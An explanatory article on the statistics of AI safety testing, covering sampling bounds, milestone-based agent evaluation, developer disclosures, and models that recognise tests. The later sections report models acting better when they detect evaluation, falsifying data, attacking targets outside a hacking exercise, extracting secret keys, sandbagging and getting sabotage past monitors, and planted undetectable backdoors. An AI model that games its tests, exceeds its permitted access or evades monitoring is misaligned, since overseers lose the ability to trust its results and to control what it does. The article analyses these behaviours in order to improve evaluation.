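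The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, with an adjustment taken from medical survival studies. In those studies, some patients leave before the researchers know how long they survive. Similarly, the testers stop sampling answers to a prompt after a preset number, so for many prompts they never see an unsafe answer. Weights correct for the prompts where they stopped too early, and calibration prompts determine how far to lower the predictions.

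The test used about 99,000 sentence openings for the small model Llama 3.2 1B to complete. Coverage was close to 90 percent at every sampling budget, whereas a simpler way of distributing the samples gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. However, with about 20,000 calibration prompts, the theorem guarantees at most 87 percent coverage at 95 percent confidence, and less if the testers can fully sample only some of the prompts.

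The guarantee requires the prompts to be independent draws from the operational distribution, but the answers to a single prompt can depend on each other. It can therefore cover an attacker who rewrites the request after each refusal, as long as the calibration data come from the same kind of attack.

The 90 percent coverage is an average over prompts, as it was over patients in diagnosis, so if fewer than 10 percent of prompts are dangerous, the bound could be wrong for all of them. Davidov and colleagues warn that a developer can't pick the prompts with the highest bounds and expect 90 percent coverage among those. An automatic classifier decided which answers were toxic, so the bound applies to the first answer the classifier flags as toxic.

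The method doesn't yet limit the chance of an unsafe answer to one in a million either. The bounds in this experiment stayed below 2,400 answers. Even if the 90 percent figure held for an individual prompt with independent answers, a bound of 2,400 would only limit that chance to about 1 in 23,000.

### Adding up the harmful answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Anyone with access to these probabilities can multiply those of the words in an answer to get the exact probability of that answer. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful answers to a fixed prompt and add up their probabilities. The sum is a lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer, since any that the search misses can only increase the total. The bound holds with certainty because it doesn't depend on a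 random sample.

There are too many possible answers to try them all, so the search extends the partial answers that are fairly probable and whose internal activations point in a direction associated with harmful text. If this method guides the search poorly, the bound will be low but still correct.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for the ingredients of an explosive, and each method could generate 1,000 tokens (word pieces). Plain sampling found no harmful answer, which gave a range of 0 to 5.2 percent for the probability of one. The guided search showed that this probability was at least 4 in 10 million. For Phi-4 and a similar request, the guided search gave a lower bound of 3 in 100 trillion, and plain sampling gave an upper bound of 28 percent.

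The upper bounds are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only a few dozen answers at most. The guided search does not lower them, since they still come from the Clopper-Pearson formula and need as many samples as before. The experiments show that the lower bounds are above zero, but not how close they are to the true probabilities, which are unknown for these prompts.

A lower bound can't certify a model, but it can refute a developer's claim. For example, finding harmful answers with a combined probability of 4 in 10 million refutes a claim that a prompt leads to harm less than once in a billion answers. The result depends on the definition of harm and on the model's settings. In these two experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, even as part of a general remark. With less randomness in the choice of words, the bound for Llama fell to 4 in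 10 billion billion.

### Agents tested one milestone at a time

An AI agent must complete many steps to do a task like setting up its own servers, so testers rarely see it finish. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues divided such tasks into milestones, started the agent from a prepared state before each one, and let it try several times. On a task with four milestones, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided attempts at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues used Bayesian statistics with flat priors to estimate an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete run succeeds.

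In use, an agent may make hundreds of attempts, each of them one try at one milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* reanalyses this record to find how many attempts it can cover. That number depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

The first step is to ask how capable the agent could be, given 40 failures. If it has the same success probability p at each milestone, the zero-failure formula gives this upper limit at 97.5 percent confidence:

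p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) ≈ 8.8%

The probabilities may also be unequal, but the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest when they are equal, at p⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

Suppose every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. It then needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, such a run can end at any of B − 3 points, so the chance of completing the task is at most

(B − 3) · p⁴

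This stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts. The formula slightly overestimates the value, because a new run can start only after the previous one has failed. A computer-assisted proof that takes this into account extends the limit to 185 attempts.

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes, with any number of failures in between. With an 8.8 percent success probability at each milestone, the chance of four or more successes is 0.8 percent in 10 attempts and more than 1 percent in 11, so the same 40 failures show that the risk is below 1 percent for only 10 attempts. In 100 attempts, this agent completes the task 98 percent of the time if it keeps its progress and less than 0.6 percent of the time if each failure sends it back to the start.

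Saved progress also increases the testing that a long campaign requires. To show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts, testers need about 1,200 failed tries if failures restart the task and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. With restarts, the number of tests grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of attempts, so 16 times as many attempts require twice as many tests. With saved progress, the number of tests grows in direct proportion to the number of attempts.

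Many tasks lie in between, with some points where the agent can save its work. The agent must get through each stretch between save points without a failure. Given enough attempts, it will almost certainly get through the short stretches, so testing them adds little. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* proves that, for rare risks, the most efficient plan eventually puts nearly all the tests on the longer stretches and divides them equally among the milestones in those stretches.

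All of these limits depend on what the paper calls the transport assumption, which is that at each milestone, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of success in use is no higher than in the test. Testing from prepared states can't check this assumption. An agent that reaches the third milestone on its own may have notes or tools that the prepared state lacks, and it may learn from its failures. It may also find a route that skips a milestone, which the model assumes is impossible. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that milestone-based estimates can be lower than the success rates of agents that do the whole task.

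Attempts can also succeed or fail together. Suppose that in 8.8 percent of campaigns some hidden condition, such as a weakness in the target's software, makes every attempt succeed, and that otherwise every attempt fails. Test attempts that each start afresh would succeed 8.8 percent of the time, as in the calculation above. But an agent in use would have an 8.8 percent chance of completing the task in four attempts, about 1,500 times the 1 in 16,600 chance it would have if attempts were independent. The paper's version of this example, with two milestones, shows why an average success rate from the test isn't enough.

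The reanalysis therefore supports a claim of at most a 1 percent chance in 169 attempts, if failures restart the task and the transport assumption holds. Phuong and colleagues gave no guarantee for repeated attempts, and neither result applies to newer models. Before making such a claim about a current agent, an evaluator should find out what the agent can save between attempts. Agents that write code usually leave files behind, so full restarts may be uncommon.

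### What developers publish

To calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, a reader needs the number of independent trials, the number of failures and a definition of each. Kaur looked for these in nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. The documents gave an exact numerator and denominator for only one harm rate, and none described how strongly the results of related trials were correlated.

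Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 gives the only exact rate, and its meaning depends on how a failure is defined. The model gave a response judged too harmful on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If one harmful answer was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 answers were harmful, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent. A claim about use would need this share, because users receive individual answers.

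Some 2026 system cards give frequencies from monitoring. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that certain unwanted actions, aimed at completing the user's task, occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". At 100 million completions a day, a rate of 0.01 percent would mean 10,000 such actions a day. Anthropic also reports that its monitoring found no instances of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Calculating an upper limit on the rate of sandbagging would require the number of completions monitored and the share of cases that the monitor catches. With a million independent completions and a monitor that catches half the cases, the limit would be about 6 in a million.

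Anthropic summarises Claude Opus 5's results on single harmful requests as "high harmless response rates". Readers can't calculate a bound on the failure rate from the word "high". Kaur points out that a developer could publish the counts and the resulting bounds without running more tests, since it already has the data.

Kaur also considered evaluation programmes outside the companies, including those of the UK government's AI Security Institute and the research organisation METR. These programmes focus more on whether a model's safety holds up against new kinds of attack than on using large samples or prompts that match real use. That may be sensible for rare harms, since one good red-team campaign can be as informative as thousands of ordinary prompts. But to interpret a campaign that finds no failure, a reader needs to know how often the same campaign succeeds against a model known to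 be dangerous and how often it succeeds against an acceptable one. Developers routinely build dangerous models for comparison, but according to Kaur almost none report the success rate against them. Even that rate would overstate the test's value if the new model recognised the campaign and behaved better as a result.

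## Models that behave differently when tested

If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, running more tests of the same kind doesn't correct the result. Suppose a coding model writes unsafe code when its files look like a real company's, and safe code otherwise. The testers invent their files, and only about 1 invented set in 100,000 looks real. After 10,000 tests without unsafe code, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 0.03 percent on the failure rate, which is correct for files like the testers' own. But if half of the model's users give it real company files, it writes unsafe code half the time.

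Doubling the sample would halve the limit, but the failure rate in use would still be 50 percent. The testers would need about 300,000 cases for a 95 percent chance of including the cue at least once, and no number would be enough if their files never look real. With ordinary distribution shift, such as too few night images, testers can often identify the missing condition and add it. Here they may not know which cue the model responds to, and the model may still recognize their imitation of real use as a test.

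### How often models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models can tell tests from real use when asked. The team collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether a user or an evaluator was likely to receive the output. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

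Developers also measure how often models recognize, without being asked, that they are being tested. They look for signs of this in the model's internal activations or in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and from OpenAI's own replay of real coding tasks. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's measurements on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2.

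| Model and material | Where the signs appeared | Share with signs of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Apollo's tests, "max" reasoning | written reasoning | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Apollo's tests, "xhigh" reasoning | written reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 in Apollo's tests, "xhigh" reasoning | written reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra on replayed coding tasks | written reasoning | 9.6% |
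| Several models in the original coding traffic | written reasoning | 0.76% |
| Anthropic's measurements on SWE-bench Verified | activations | about 26% |
| Anthropic's measurements on real conversations | activations | under 1% |
| Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's audit | activations, linked to a choice | 43% |

Models are writing more often that they recognize a test. The audit figure was 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Anthropic models, and Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did. Models also recognize tests more often than they mention them. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo that models without a chain of thought mention tests less than 1 percent of the time, but don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of them.

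### What recognition does to behaviour

In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Ordinarily this would support an upper limit of about 0.25 percent on the rate of falsification. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it saw Astra recognise that it was being tested so often that it didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment (whether it does what its developers intend).

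Measuring the effect requires running the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using an environment that tempts agents to cheat and adding a line to the prompt that said the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57 percent without it and 53 percent with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment.

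Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, the test overstates the danger to real targets. However, in earlier incidents other developers' models had wrongly described their surroundings as simulated before breaking the rules, so the institute is running further experiments.

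The 43 percent figure for Mythos 5.2 is the share of transcripts in which a judge model linked internal signs that the model recognised a test to a specific choice. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether those choices made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers can't correct the failure rates in the audit. Recognising a test appears to affect behaviour in at least some models. In several studies that Li and colleagues cite, safety-relevant behaviour changed when researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals of recognition.

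### How wrong a black-box test can be

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates a minimum error for tests of a model that responds to a cue. Let ε be the probability that a test case contains the cue, and δ the probability that a case in deployment does. Every output has a loss between 0 and 1. The loss gap L is the difference between the model's average loss with the cue and without it, so L is 1 if the model is always harmful with the cue and never without it. The tester runs m independent cases, sees only the outputs, and estimates the average loss in deployment.

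The proof compares two models. One is safe everywhere, and the other gives exactly the same outputs unless a case contains the cue. Their average losses in deployment differ by δL. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the test cases contains the cue, and the tester sees the same outputs from both models. The tester then has to give the same estimate for both, and it must be wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them. From this, Srivastava derives a lower bound on the expected error for whichever model the tester estimates worse:

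expected error ≥ (δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m

In the example of the coding model, ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.5, L = 1 and m = 10,000. The chance that no test case contains the cue is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.905, so the expected error in the worst case is at least 0.125 × 0.905 ≈ 0.11. With 300,000 tests, the bound falls to 0.006. If ε is zero, it stays at 0.125 however many tests there are.

The true minimum is higher than Srivastava's bound, because the proof loses a factor of two by treating the estimate as a guess between the two models. Whenever the outputs are the same, the tester's errors for the two models add up to at least δL, and averaging them gives a bound of (δL/2) · (1 − ε)^m, or 0.23 in the example. A tester who ran no tests and always answered 0.25 would be wrong by 0.25 for either model, so ten thousand tests can reduce the worst-case error by only about a tenth.

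The theorem assumes that the two models behave identically on every case without the cue, so an unsafe model that occasionally differs on such cases is easier to catch. It also assumes that the tester draws cases at random instead of searching for the cue. For testers who choose each question after seeing earlier answers, Srivastava proves only a bound of (εL/4) · (1 − mε), about 2 in a million here. In that proof, the cue is chosen at random, so it is as rare in use as in tests.

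Srivastava constructed the unsafe model for the proof and writes that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models are like it. The recognition scores don't show whether they are, because models with very different values of ε can have the same score. A model that identified half of all real conversations with certainty and couldn't tell the other half from tests would have an AUROC of 0.75. If it misbehaved only when certain, δ would be 0.5 and ε would be zero. A model that mistook a quarter of tests for real use, and a quarter of real use for tests, would have the same AUROC, but a few dozen tests would expose it. Telling these models apart requires measuring ε, and even a model that mistook none of the 413 test transcripts for real use could have an ε of up to about 0.7 percent.

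In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes this as an identification problem. A test identifies a model as aligned only if every model that isn't aligned would produce different results. If models may respond to signs of testing, a finite test can't rule out one that complies only during tests. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to follow a rule when the prompt openly indicated an evaluation. The model complied perfectly with those prompts, but less reliably when the prompt only implied an evaluation. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore be used to make a model's compliance depend on signs of testing. A model might also respond to accidental features of benchmarks without any strategy, and its test results would look the same. Tests are still useful because a failed test shows that the model can misbehave.

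### Behaviour that someone has planted

In Srivastava's example, a tester who tries enough cases eventually meets the cue. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer can prevent this. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a secret signal. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a backdoor so that no efficient black-box test finds even one input on which the altered model differs from the honest one. Trying every possible input would reveal the backdoor, but no computer could finish. They also proved that, for some restricted kinds of model, even full access to the weights doesn't help a tester detect the backdoor.

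These theorems are about sabotage and give no reason to think that ordinary training creates such backdoors. A user who doesn't know the secret will practically never trigger one, so a certificate for ordinary use can hold for a model that has a backdoor. The certificate doesn't cover inputs from someone who knows the secret, because nobody sampled those for the test.

### Drawing test cases from real use

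If the test cases come from the operational distribution, ε equals δ. With δ = 0.5, a sample of ten cases misses the cue less than one time in a thousand, and the ordinary bounds apply again.

OpenAI came close to this by replaying 54,218 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, Codex. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra write that turn, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 serious actions that a user would probably object to, such as extracting a secret key without permission, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the upper limit on Astra's rate of such actions would be about 0.08 percent.

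The rates of 9.6 and 0.76 percent in the table suggest that the replay was still somewhat recognisable. Because the original traffic came from several models, OpenAI puts more weight on another check, in which a judge model compared replayed turns with the originals. The judge mistook the replayed turn for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. On tasks where neither model's reasoning showed recognition, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than its predecessor, close to the 53 percent for all tasks.

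This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor on such tasks, but weaker evidence that the 0.08 percent figure is accurate. Astra showed that it recognized the test in 9.6 percent of cases. If we assume nothing about how it would have behaved in those cases without recognizing the test, the upper limit on that figure rises to nearly 10 percent.

Replay also depends on future tasks resembling past ones and on the replay itself containing no cue that it is a test. Li and colleagues found a possible cue in the older messages. Models rated conversations from Claude models as more like real use than those from GPT or Gemini models, even after the researchers replaced up to nine of the last messages. A model may therefore detect that it didn't write the earlier part of a conversation.

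### Looking at internal activations

A tester with access to a model's activations can train a probe, a small program that reports whether a hidden state is present, such as the model treating a case as real use. Srivastava defines the probe's quality γ as the share of cases with the state that it detects, plus the share of cases without the state that it correctly clears, minus 1. A perfect probe has γ = 1, and guessing gives 0. According to the paper, the tester can estimate the average loss in deployment to within ε_R, with a chance of error of at most η, from

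m ≥ (18 / (γ² · ε_R²)) · ln(12/η)

cases from deployment and the same number from tests. For an estimate to within 0.05 at 95 percent confidence, that is about 62,000 cases of each kind if γ is 0.8, and about 990,000 if γ is 0.2. The rarity of the cue in tests no longer appears in the formula.

However, the proof has a gap. It counts every test case when estimating how harmful the model is in the hidden state, although only cases with the cue are informative about that. With ε = 0.00001, 62,000 test cases contain the cue 0.6 times on average. The formula therefore can't hold when the cue is rare in testing, which is the situation that makes a probe attractive. A probe can still estimate how often the hidden state occurs in real use, and the number of cases needed for this grows with 1/γ². To learn how much harm results, somebody has to judge outputs from real cases. By Hoeffding's inequality,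 about 740 judged cases are enough to estimate the average loss to within 0.05 without any probe.

The tester also has to know γ, which requires examples where the model's hidden state is already known. Anthropic's rates of 26 percent in tests and under 1 percent in real conversations suggest that activations carry the information. A tester could suppress the signal for recognition and repeat the test, but the result would describe an altered model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. They also warn that partially understanding a model can create false confidence.

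### Monitoring after release

Monitoring covers real use, so it would expose the coding model from the first example within a few conversations. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's external use that involves tools. The betting tests from hiring audits would let OpenAI check the results continuously. If monitoring covers all use, the model also has no unmonitored cases in which to behave differently.

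Monitoring adds the assumption that the monitor notices failures. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. Monitoring also finds a failure only after it has happened, which is too late if even one failure is unacceptable. And if a future event would trigger a failure, monitoring can't detect that failure before the event occurs.

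### Proofs with the help of an untrusted developer

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited resources questions a more powerful prover that it doesn't trust. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but the verifier will almost always reject a false one, whatever the prover answers. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to trained models. The prover is a developer who claims that a model's error is close to the lowest that any model in a given class could achieve. The verifier can estimate the model's error from a modest held-out sample, but showing that no other model in the class does much better would normally take about as much data as training.

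Verifying a model can take much less data than training it if the developer helps. For one class of models with complexity d, training needs a number of examples proportional to d, while verification needs roughly √d. If d is 10,000, verification needs about a hundredth as many examples, ignoring constants. The developer supplies a description of how the data are distributed, and checking that description takes less data than working it out. For another class, verification needs almost as many examples as training. These results are theorems about simple mathematical classes, and no one has such a protocol for a large language model.

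The verifier no longer has to trust the developer, but still needs random, correctly labelled examples from the operational distribution. A model with hidden behaviour can pass if the verifier's sample doesn't contain the cue that triggers it. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* by having a model prove each answer to a simple checking program. They trained a small network to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers this way. Because the program checks every answer in use, it doesn't matter whether the model can recognise a test. But the program needs a precise definition of a correct answer, which most learned systems lack.
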